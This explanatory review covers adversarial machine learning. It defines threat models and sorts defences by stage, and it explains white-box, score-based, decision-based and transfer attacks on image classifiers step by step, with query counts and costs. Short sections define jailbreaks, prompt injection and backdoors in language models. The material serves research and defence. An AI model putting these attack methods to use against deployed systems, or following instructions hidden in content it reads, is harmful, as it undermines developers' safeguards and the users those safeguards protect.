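# Classifying adversarial attacks by attacker knowledge and defences by stage: white-box, gray-box and black-box, and where the scheme fails

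## Attacks, defences and threat models: the basic terms

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. The best-known attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. Black and white stickers on a stop sign have led image classifiers to label it a speed limit sign. Surveys of the field usually classify attacks as white-box, gray-box or black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the model, and classify defences by where they act. Detection flags or rejects suspect inputs or outputs. Purification transforms an input before it reaches the model, to remove any attack. Robust training changes the model's weights during training or fine-tuning, and robust inference changes how the trained model computes its answer at run time.

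The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, from evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) describes evasion as the most common kind.

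### Weights, logits and gradients

A trained classifier is a mathematical function that takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each possible answer. The scores also depend on the model's weights, written θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Image classifiers often have millions of weights, and large language models have billions or more.

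The raw scores are the logits. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the manual of an open-source library from IBM, write them Z(x) and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x))

The classifier's output is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. A CIFAR-10 classifier therefore maps 3,072 numbers to ten logits and then to one label. Similarly, at each step of writing, a language model takes the text so far and computes one logit for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next.

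Training needs a measure of the model's error, called the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log F_y(x), where y is the correct label. It is 0.11 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be changed, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Developers compute the gradient with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 3,072 slopes, one per pixel value, which show whether to raise or lower each value to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure, works back through the network layer by layer and can compute either gradient with little computation, but it needs the weights.

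Whether an attacker has the weights depends on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware, compute its gradients and retrain it. With a model behind an API (application programming interface), the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send inputs and receive outputs. NIST notes that some of these services return only an answer, while others add probabilities. An ordinary API returns no gradients, but an attacker can estimate them from many answers or use the gradients of a similar model instead.

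### Adversarial examples

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation. Given an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that achieves

max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where L is the loss. In words: among all changes of size at most ε, find the one that makes the loss largest. If the model then labels x + δ wrongly, x + δ is an adversarial example. The number ε is the perturbation budget. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every pixel value, but none by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. Researchers also use the L2 size, which is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L0 size, which counts the changed pixels. In a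 targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label; in an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why so small a change can matter, using a model simple enough to work through by hand. Take a classifier with a single score, s = w·x + b, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative score "dog". It has 3,072 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is simply w. The attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight, so that each change pushes the score up. The total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

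(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Suppose the score was −0.40, which corresponds to a 60% probability of "dog". The attack raises it to 0.56, a 64% probability of "cat", and no pixel value has moved by more than about 3%. (Values already at 0 or 1 have no room to move in one direction, so in a real image the shift would be somewhat smaller.)

If each input moved up or down by ε at random, the effects would mostly cancel, and this model's score would typically shift by only about 0.017. The attack works because every small change moves the score in the same direction, so the total shift grows with the number of inputs. If the weights stayed the same size, a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, would allow a shift of about 47.

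Goodfellow and colleagues tried the linear attack on a model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. This budget is large but leaves the digits legible. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, gave to a photograph.

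*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a change within the budget should be too small to alter the input's true class, so a changed prediction is an error. This assumption suits images better than some other data. A malware writer, for example, can rewrite any amount of a program as long as it still does its damage.

For most networks, nobody can compute the exact maximum in the formula. An attack algorithm looks for a damaging δ, but the one it finds can seldom be proved to be the worst. If the attack fails on an image, that image may still have an adversarial example.

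### Threat models

A threat model states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, because it specifies what the defence guarantees. In malware detection, for example, the attacker's goal is to make a malicious program pass as benign, not the reverse. Capabilities may be limited by a rule such as allowing no pixel value to change by more than 8/255. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system; in one common case, they can see the predicted label but not the model's weights.

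Without these terms, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which defeats every classifier. Attackers must also keep to the threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to be robust to changes with an L2 size of at most 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of change may teach the field something useful but does not break the defence.

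The labels white-box, gray-box and black-box describe only what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, but authors need to state whether the attacker also knows the defence. A black-box attacker does not know the target's weights and sees at most its outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and what that includes varies between papers.

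These labels don't specify the attacker's goal or what the attacker may change. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 and one who may repaint the whole picture can both be called white-box, though hardly any defence could withstand the second. Even so, the labels are often treated as the whole threat model. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's capabilities, goals and access, but then divides threat models into white-box, gray-box and black-box, a division that covers only access. The distinction between knowledge and capability also varies by source: NIST lists the ability to send queries as a capability, while Tallam includes it in the definition of a black-box attacker.

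### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attacks on large language models added two more terms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should block. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

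Both differ from the adversarial example of image research, which has a correct label to compare with and an original input to stay close to. A jailbreak usually has neither, so the attacker may write anything. The attack succeeds if the model produces output that the developer forbade, which somebody has to judge. Text also has no equivalent of the 3% change, because words are discrete and a single substitution can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The techniques still overlap, and some attackers search for jailbreaks by optimising a loss, much as they would for an image.

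In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's restrictions, whereas in prompt injection an outsider works against the user or the application by hiding instructions in content that the outsider controls. These instructions need not request anything that a safety filter would block. For example, forwarding an email is an ordinary task, and it is an attack here only because the request came from the outsider.

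The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definition of prompt injection, as reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application to attach untrusted input to a trusted prompt that its developer wrote. One of his examples is a translation service that attaches whatever the user types to a fixed instruction to translate it into Spanish. On this definition, the user can be the attacker too. NIST therefore distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the main user supplies the instructions, from indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants them in outside material, such as a web page.

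### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack reaches its goal. Research on image classifiers tends to report robust accuracy, and research on jailbreaks tends to report attack success rates.

Results from Mądry and colleagues show how much robust accuracy depends on the threat model. They trained one CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, then tested it with a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 while varying the number of attack steps and the network on which they computed the gradients.

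| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps | A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

A developer could report a robust accuracy of 86% or 46% for the same weights and budget. Most of that gap comes from what the attacker knows, since an attacker without the weights has to work on a substitute, and the result depends heavily on how well the substitute matches the original. The three attacks on the network itself share one threat model, and among them the extra steps alone lower robust accuracy by ten points. Because a better attack can always lower it, measured robust accuracy is best treated as an upper limit on the true value.

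RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes results comparable by testing every entry on CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 and a standard battery of attacks called AutoAttack. An ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack. In April 2026 the top entry scored 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. Scores still depend on the strength of the attack. The sixteenth-place entry scored 71.28% against the standard battery, but 64.20% after evaluators added adversarial examples built on the network its designers had started from.

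Attack success rates are more ambiguous, first because the denominator can be all images or only those the network classified correctly before the attack. After the 20-step attack in the table, the network mislabels 54.2% of all images, which includes the 12.7% it mislabelled before the attack if the attack corrected none of those mistakes. Under that assumption, the success rate among the 87.3% it had classified correctly is 41.5 out of 87.3, or 48%.

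With language models, the choice between counting attempts and counting targets can matter far more. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent try. If the attacker may try 100 times on every forbidden request, the attack will succeed at least once on about 63% of the requests. Both figures are attack success rates for the same attack on the same model. They differ because of the number of tries, an attacker capability that is stated only in the threat model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use jailbreaking as their running example to argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons of attack success rates that are not comparable, or on measurements of low validity.

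## How surveys came to sort attacks by knowledge and defences by stage

The first taxonomies of attacks on machine learning sorted them by criteria other than the attacker's knowledge. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks along three axes, with systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. The first is whether the attack alters the training process (causative) or exploits weaknesses in the trained system (exploratory). The second is whether it gets hostile input past the system (integrity) or makes the system block legitimate input (availability). The third is whether the attacker targets a particular input or does not mind which inputs the system gets wrong. The axes are independent, so they give eight classes of attack.

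Suppose a spammer sends messages full of ordinary business vocabulary, so that a filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks genuine mail. This is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. A spammer who rewords a single advertisement until the filter lets it through is making an exploratory, targeted attack on integrity. Each attack would keep its class whether or not the spammer had a copy of the filter. The taxonomy was meant to describe security as a game between attacker and defender, in which the class of attack sets the rules and what each side stands to lose.

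### Knowledge becomes an axis

*Adversarial machine learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gave a taxonomy of attacks on online learning algorithms, which keep updating as new data arrives. It separately explored the limits of what an adversary knows about the learning algorithm, the feature space (the set of measurements a system takes of each input, such as which words an email contains), the training data and the input data. An attacker can know one of these without the others, so an attacker's knowledge does not fall on a single scale from none to full.

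Biggio and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), reduced attacker knowledge to two levels. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the feature space and the type of classifier, but has neither the trained classifier nor its training data, so they collect similar data and train a surrogate model. Biggio and colleagues wanted to evaluate security by measuring how quickly a detector fails in each case as the attacker changes more of the input.

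*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot et al., 2016) ordered adversaries by goal and by knowledge. The goals ranged from lowering a classifier's confidence to forcing a chosen wrong label on a chosen input. The five levels of knowledge ranged from the network's architecture and training data down to a collection of sample inputs and outputs. Attacks became harder as the goal became more specific and the attacker knew less. The terms "white-box" and "black-box", borrowed from software testing, refer to the two ends of a range of knowledge like this one.

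In a 2020 survey, Machado and colleagues built on earlier taxonomies, including those of Barreno and Huang, to classify attacks along six axes. Three come from the 2006 scheme: the attacker's influence, the security violation (with privacy as a third kind) and the specificity of the attack. To these they added the attacker's knowledge, the computation (one step or many) and the approach, meaning how the algorithm finds its perturbation. The meaning of "targeted" also changed, from aimed at a particular input in the 2006 scheme to aimed at a particular wrong label in the 2020 survey.

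The same survey tabulates 33 attack algorithms, and the table suggests why knowledge became so popular as a way to sort them. It lists 17 algorithms as white-box only and 14 as black-box only. Another can be either white-box or black-box, and just one has a gray-box label, alongside a black-box one. All 17 white-box algorithms use gradients. The black-box algorithms are more varied:

- six rely on the target's decisions;
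- three approximate a gradient numerically;
- four use gradients, obtained without the target's weights;
- one uses scores or transfer.

Anyone who knows that an algorithm in this table is white-box therefore knows roughly how it works. The label divides the literature into two groups of similar size, which some axes do not. Machado and colleagues left computation out of the table because all but two of the algorithms are iterative, and they left out influence because it does not depend on the algorithm.

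### Defences, from techniques to stages

Researchers took longer to settle on a way to sort defences. *SoK* (2016), an overview of security and privacy in machine learning, went through both attacks and defences in pipeline order, from training to inference, when a trained model handles new inputs. Attackers interfere with training mostly by altering or injecting training samples. They have more options at inference, where they can push the model towards outputs of their choice or query it many times to extract it. The survey described the science of defences as somewhat less well developed than that of attacks.

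Machado and colleagues wrote their survey from the defender's point of view, because they thought earlier surveys had paid too little attention to defences. They sorted defences first by objective. A proactive defence makes the model itself classify adversarial images correctly. A reactive defence works as a filter that detects such images before they reach the classifier, then discards them or sends them for repair. Their second axis, approach, has six values:

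- gradient masking;
- auxiliary detection models;
- statistical methods;
- preprocessing;
- ensembles of classifiers;
- proximity measurements.

These are families of technique, and some of them group dissimilar defences together. The gradient masking family, for example, includes both adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and defences that only deprive the attacker of useful gradients.

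Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that surveys of different defences used inconsistent taxonomies, so nobody could judge the overall robustness of a system. Adversarial training, for example, works against adversarial examples but may not work against a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later sets off with a trigger in the input. A survey that covers only one of these attacks can make a defence look better than it is. To fix this, they sorted defences for image classification first by five stages in the life of a model.

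| Stage | What the defender has | Attacks | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The training data and a choice of architecture | Adversarial examples, backdoors | Robust architectures, detection of poisoned data |
| Training | Full control of the training process | Adversarial examples, backdoors | Adversarial training, secure training on poisoned data |
| Post-training | A model that may contain a backdoor, perhaps with a little clean data | Backdoors | Detection or removal of the backdoor |
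| Deployment | A compressed model on a device or platform | Attacks that alter the stored weights | Fault-tolerant models, fingerprints that reveal tampering |
| Inference | Only the incoming inputs | Adversarial examples, backdoors | Detection, purification, randomised answers |

The second column makes this arrangement useful. Each stage corresponds to what the defender can still change, much as white-box and black-box correspond to what the attacker knows. For example, a company that has downloaded a finished model can skip the first two rows.

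The table also shows that detection is a task rather than a stage, since it occurs in three of the five rows, where defenders inspect a training sample, a whole model or an incoming input. The common division of defences into detection, purification, robust training and robust inference therefore fits the life cycle poorly, because it divides them partly by stage and partly by task. For adversarial examples, robust training belongs to the training stage and the other three belong to inference.

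### One survey, six kinds of model

*Safety at Scale* (2025) applies both ways of sorting to a much larger literature. It covers six kinds of model:

- vision foundation models, which are large general-purpose image models;
- large language models;
- vision-language pre-training models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with text;
- vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text;
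- diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step;
- agents, which use a large model to plan and carry out actions.

The survey separates attacks from defences within each chapter and distinguishes ten types of attack overall. It then sorts each type on two levels, category and subcategory. The category is either the threat model, such as white-box, gray-box or black-box, or a "subtask", such as detection, purification, robust training or tuning, or robust inference. The subcategory is the technique. For example, a transfer attack on a vision transformer (an image model that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) is an adversarial attack in the category black-box and the subcategory transfer-based.

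The survey collected papers by searching for keywords covering types of model and types of threat, and those that were not technical or not about safety were removed by hand. It then sorted the remaining papers into categories by their setting and the type of attack or defence. It gives no rules for borderline cases and no measure of how often two readers agreed, so the labels rest on judgement. The collection grew from 390 technical papers in an earlier version to 574. About 60% of the work concerns attacks and 40% defences, or roughly 340 papers against 230. The survey treats this as a gap that defence researchers should close, but the split measures how much researchers have written about each side, not how well each side is doing.

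The survey sorts only some attacks by attacker knowledge. It divides backdoor attacks on language models into data poisoning, training manipulation and direct changes to the weights. It sorts attacks that copy a language model by whether they target its fine-tuning or its alignment, the training that gives it its values and limits. The categories for defences vary more, as the next table shows. Its last column counts adversarial training and tuning as robust training.

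| Models | Defences against | Categories in the chapter | Which of the four named kinds appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | Adversarial examples | Adversarial training, detection, robust architecture, purification | Detection, purification, robust training |
| Vision-language pre-training | Adversarial examples | Detection, adversarial training, adversarial prompt tuning, adversarial contrastive tuning | Detection, robust training |
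| Language models | Adversarial examples | Detection, robust inference | Detection, robust inference |
| Language models | Jailbreaks | Input defence, output defence, ensemble defence, defences against fine-tuning attacks | None |
| Language models | Backdoors | Detection, removal, robust training, robust inference | Detection, robust training, robust inference |
| Vision-language models | Jailbreaks | Detection, prevention | Detection |
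| Diffusion models | Jailbreaks | Concept erasure, inference guidance | None |
| Diffusion models | Backdoors | Detection, removal | Detection |
| Agents | Indirect prompt injection | White-box, black-box | None |
| Embodied agents (robots and vehicles) | All attacks | Active monitoring, self-recovery, input moderation, safety alignment | None |

No row contains all four kinds. The row for vision transformers has three, with robust architecture in place of robust inference, and the row for backdoors in language models has three, with removal in place of purification. The survey's summary tables also do not always match its text. For example, its table of jailbreak defences for language models includes a robust inference category that the chapter's text omits.

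Some of the variation has good technical reasons. Developers train vision-language models on data from across the web, and full adversarial training at that scale takes too much compute. Most researchers therefore adjust only a small part of the system, such as a learned prompt, and the chapter has separate categories for these lighter methods. Diffusion models can draw forbidden things, and concept erasure changes the weights so that they no longer can. In a jailbreak the harm lies in the answer, so a defender can also check the output, which makes little sense for an image classifier that returns only a label.

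Other differences come from mixing principles of classification. The chapter on language models says it classifies jailbreak defences by the stage at which they intervene. The input and output categories fit that description, but an ensemble defence combines several models or defences, wherever they act, and the last category is named after the attack. In the vision-language chapter, "prevention" covers a method that adds a defensive prompt, one that adjusts the model's internal activations while it runs, and BlueSuffix, which purifies images and text before they reach the model. The agents chapter lists BlueSuffix under detection.

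The survey uses a different table layout for agents. The category names the part of the system under attack, such as memory or tools, and a separate column gives the attacker's access to the underlying language model, or the defender's access if the entry is a defence. The chapter therefore calls a defence against indirect prompt injection white-box if it needs the model's internals and black-box if it does not. This distinction matters to anyone who builds a product on another company's model. The survey argues elsewhere that practical defences should work in black-box settings, because defenders may not have the weights.

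### Comparable methods and empty cells

A taxonomy helps a researcher find methods to compare. Someone with a new transfer attack on vision transformers will find ten earlier ones in the table of *Safety at Scale*, all tested on the image dataset ImageNet and many on the same few models. The five white-box attacks in the table would be a poor comparison, since they give the attacker far more information. The survey deliberately leaves out experimental detail, so the table does not give perturbation budgets, numbers of queries or success rates. The researcher still has to check that attacks with the same label have matching threat models.

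Sorting attacks and defences can also reveal patterns in how researchers test them. Researchers have tried attacks on vision transformers across a wide range of datasets, but have tested defences mostly on ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets. The survey concludes that defences struggle to generalise across datasets, but they have rarely been tested on other datasets, so this conclusion goes further than the evidence.

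Empty or nearly empty table cells point to areas with little or no research. For vision-language pre-training models, the survey lists 11 black-box attacks and says that they rely mainly on transfer, with query attacks "rarely explored". Its table doesn't show this gap because that chapter divides black-box attacks by whether the perturbation is made for one input or works on many. Yet a defence against query attacks already exists. AdvQDet tracks successive queries and can detect an attack within three. The imbalance is similar for vision transformers, with ten transfer attacks and one query attack in the table. For the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images, the table lists nine adversarial attacks and one defence.

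Some cells are empty only because of the survey's scope. All 12 prompt injection attacks on language models in its table are black-box because the chapter covers only black-box attacks on models offered as a service. The white-box cell would be empty however many white-box attacks existed. Since the knowledge label can't distinguish between attacks in this chapter, the survey instead separates attacks that people write by hand from those that an algorithm generates. A change in scope can also fill a cell. The earlier version of the survey placed all jailbreaks of language models under a black-box heading, while the later table lists 25 black-box jailbreaks and five white-box ones, two of which work by fine-tuning the model.

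## White-box and black-box attacks: what each kind of access allows

A white-box attacker of an image classifier can compute the gradient of the loss exactly. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the target's outputs, use another model's gradient instead, or search for an adversarial image without gradients. Depending on the method, attacking a single image can take from zero to several million queries.

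### White-box attacks

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1. No attack within the budget can do better against a linear classifier, and FGSM often works on deep networks too. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of their FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

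Projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is a projection that brings the image back within the budget. For a budget of 8/255, the projection clips each pixel value, so one that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. With steps of 2/255, the attacker can reach either limit from the original value in four steps, and can use later steps to reverse the direction of change for any pixel whose slope has changed sign. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, distinguishes PGD from the older basic iterative method by its random starting point, which helps the attacker avoid getting stuck at a poor local maximum.

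Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), changes the objective. Instead of fixing the size of the change and maximising the loss, the attacker looks for a small change that produces a chosen label t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest other logit. If the target label has a logit of 3 and the highest other logit is 5, then f is 2. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the attacker can focus on shrinking the change. A larger κ requires a wider margin, which helps if the example is meant for another model. The constant c balances the two terms, and attackers usually try several values. Carlini and Wagner also write each pixel value as (tanh(w)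 + 1)/2 and optimise w, which keeps the pixels in the valid range without clipping.

Working with logits avoids a weakness of cross-entropy. If a network gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and 79.67% when they attacked it using cross-entropy. Accuracy fell to 41.16% when they used a loss based on differences between logits and aimed at several wrong labels in turn.

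### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defences have to choose a loss, a step size and a number of steps, and a poor choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, the standard suite behind RobustBench's scores, to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD with a logit-based loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
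- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, also aimed at nine labels;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack with 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD begins with a large step size of 2ε. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far. The logit-based loss, called the difference of logits ratio, is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, with the sign reversed. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first label correct, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves the loss unchanged, so scaling up a network's logits doesn't weaken the attack.

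Under AutoAttack, an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from published defence papers, excluding defences that use randomness. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. On the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since an attack designed for a particular defence may reduce its accuracy further.

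### Score-based attacks

A score-based attacker can submit inputs and see the probability of every class. The most direct way to estimate a gradient from these scores is by central differences. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where f is the loss computed from the scores, h is a small number and eᵢ is a change to value i alone. This takes two queries per value, so one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 values, needs 6,144 queries. A 20-step PGD attack would need 122,880. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes images with 268,203 values, and a single gradient costs 536,406 queries.

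In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used central differences to estimate slopes without computing a full gradient. Their attack has an objective like Carlini and Wagner's, but uses the logarithms of the returned probabilities in place of logits. Each iteration estimates the slopes for 128 values and updates only those, which takes 256 queries. For large images, the attack searches for a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation and enlarges it to full size. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 100% of untargeted attempts and 96.8% of targeted ones, with changes about as small as those made by Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which succeeded on 100% of both. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of untargeted attempts within 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. Getting the network to label one picture of a bagel as a grand piano took 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries.

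Random directions are cheaper. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that changes all the pixels at once. The attacker draws n vectors u of random noise, tests each one in both directions, and averages them, weighted by the difference in the target label's probability P:

g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σⱼ uⱼ [P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ)]

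where σ sets the size of the noise. The attacker then follows this estimate with PGD.

The estimate is rough, but it gives the attacker more progress per query than measuring the gradient one coordinate at a time. Suppose the attacker tests 50 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, using 100 queries. If the loss is nearly linear around the image, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient will be about √(50/3,123), or 0.13. A short step along the estimate therefore changes the loss by about 13% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. The estimate uses 1.6% of the 6,144 queries needed to measure every coordinate, so the attacker makes about eight times as much progress per query.

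Ilyas and colleagues tested three levels of feedback on Inception-v3. They limited perturbations to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and chose a target label at random for each image. The last column of the table gives the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quoted for a commercial image API, and ignores the API's free allowance.

| Feedback from each query | Success rate | Median queries | Cost of median attack |
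|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The median attack in the first row used about 2% of the queries that central differences would need for one gradient. For the other two rows, the attacker starts from an image of the target class and gradually brings it closer to the original while keeping the target label ranked first. When the API returns no scores, the attacker adds random noise to the image many times and counts how often the model still returns the target label, as a substitute for its probability. These repeated queries account for much of the increase to 2.7 million, a figure based on 100 images rather than 1,000. The same paper reports a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for only a few of its several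 thousand labels.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without a gradient estimate altogether. Their attack is a random search:

1. Add vertical stripes to the image, raising or lowering each colour value by the full ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and reset the change inside it to +ε or −ε, chosen at random for each colour.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it narrows the gap between the correct label and its closest rival, and otherwise discard it.
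4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes.

Each trial uses one query, and nearly every pixel value stays changed by the maximum allowed amount throughout. On several ImageNet networks, untargeted attacks of this kind needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack with the same type of limit on pixel changes. A defence that works only by making gradients useless doesn't stop this kind of attack.

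Researchers are still reducing the number of queries that black-box attacks need. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) observed that an attacker who only tries to lower the correct label's probability can waste queries by drifting between rival labels. They instead switch early to a targeted attack on whichever wrong label is leading. In 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers, this raised the success rate of random-search attacks by up to 27 percentage points. Switching made no useful difference to attacks whose loss already compares the correct label with its closest rival, as the original Square Attack does.

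### Decision-based attacks

A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. Small changes to a correctly classified image usually leave the label the same, so an attacker who starts there learns nothing from most queries. Decision-based attackers therefore start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original image. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones.

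Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attacker starts with a misclassified image and tries a small random step along the boundary between right and wrong labels, followed by a small step towards the original image. If the new image is still misclassified, the attacker keeps it; otherwise, they discard it and try again. They adjust the step size as they go. On standard image tasks, the final changes were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks.

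HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, replaces most of this random walk with an estimated direction. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, goes through its steps, which for an untargeted attack are as follows:

1. Add random noise to the original image until the label changes.
2. Search between the noisy image and the original for a point on the boundary, halving the interval with each query.
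3. Query small random changes around that point. Those that keep the wrong label count for their direction, and those that restore the correct label count against it. The average approximates the gradient.
4. Take a step in that direction and return to step 2.

Step 2 takes few queries, since ten are enough to locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the interval. Step 3 uses most of the queries, because the attacker learns from each one only which side of the boundary the input is on. HopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries than several earlier decision-based attacks. A later method, RayS, avoids estimating gradients. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) explains that RayS turns the search for the nearest boundary into a choice among a finite set of directions.

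### Transfer attacks

Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, so an attacker can build them on a surrogate model and use them against the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes a strict form of this attack, in which the attacker has full access to the surrogate and sends the target no queries while building the examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this setting "no-box" and reserve "black-box" for attackers who can query the target.

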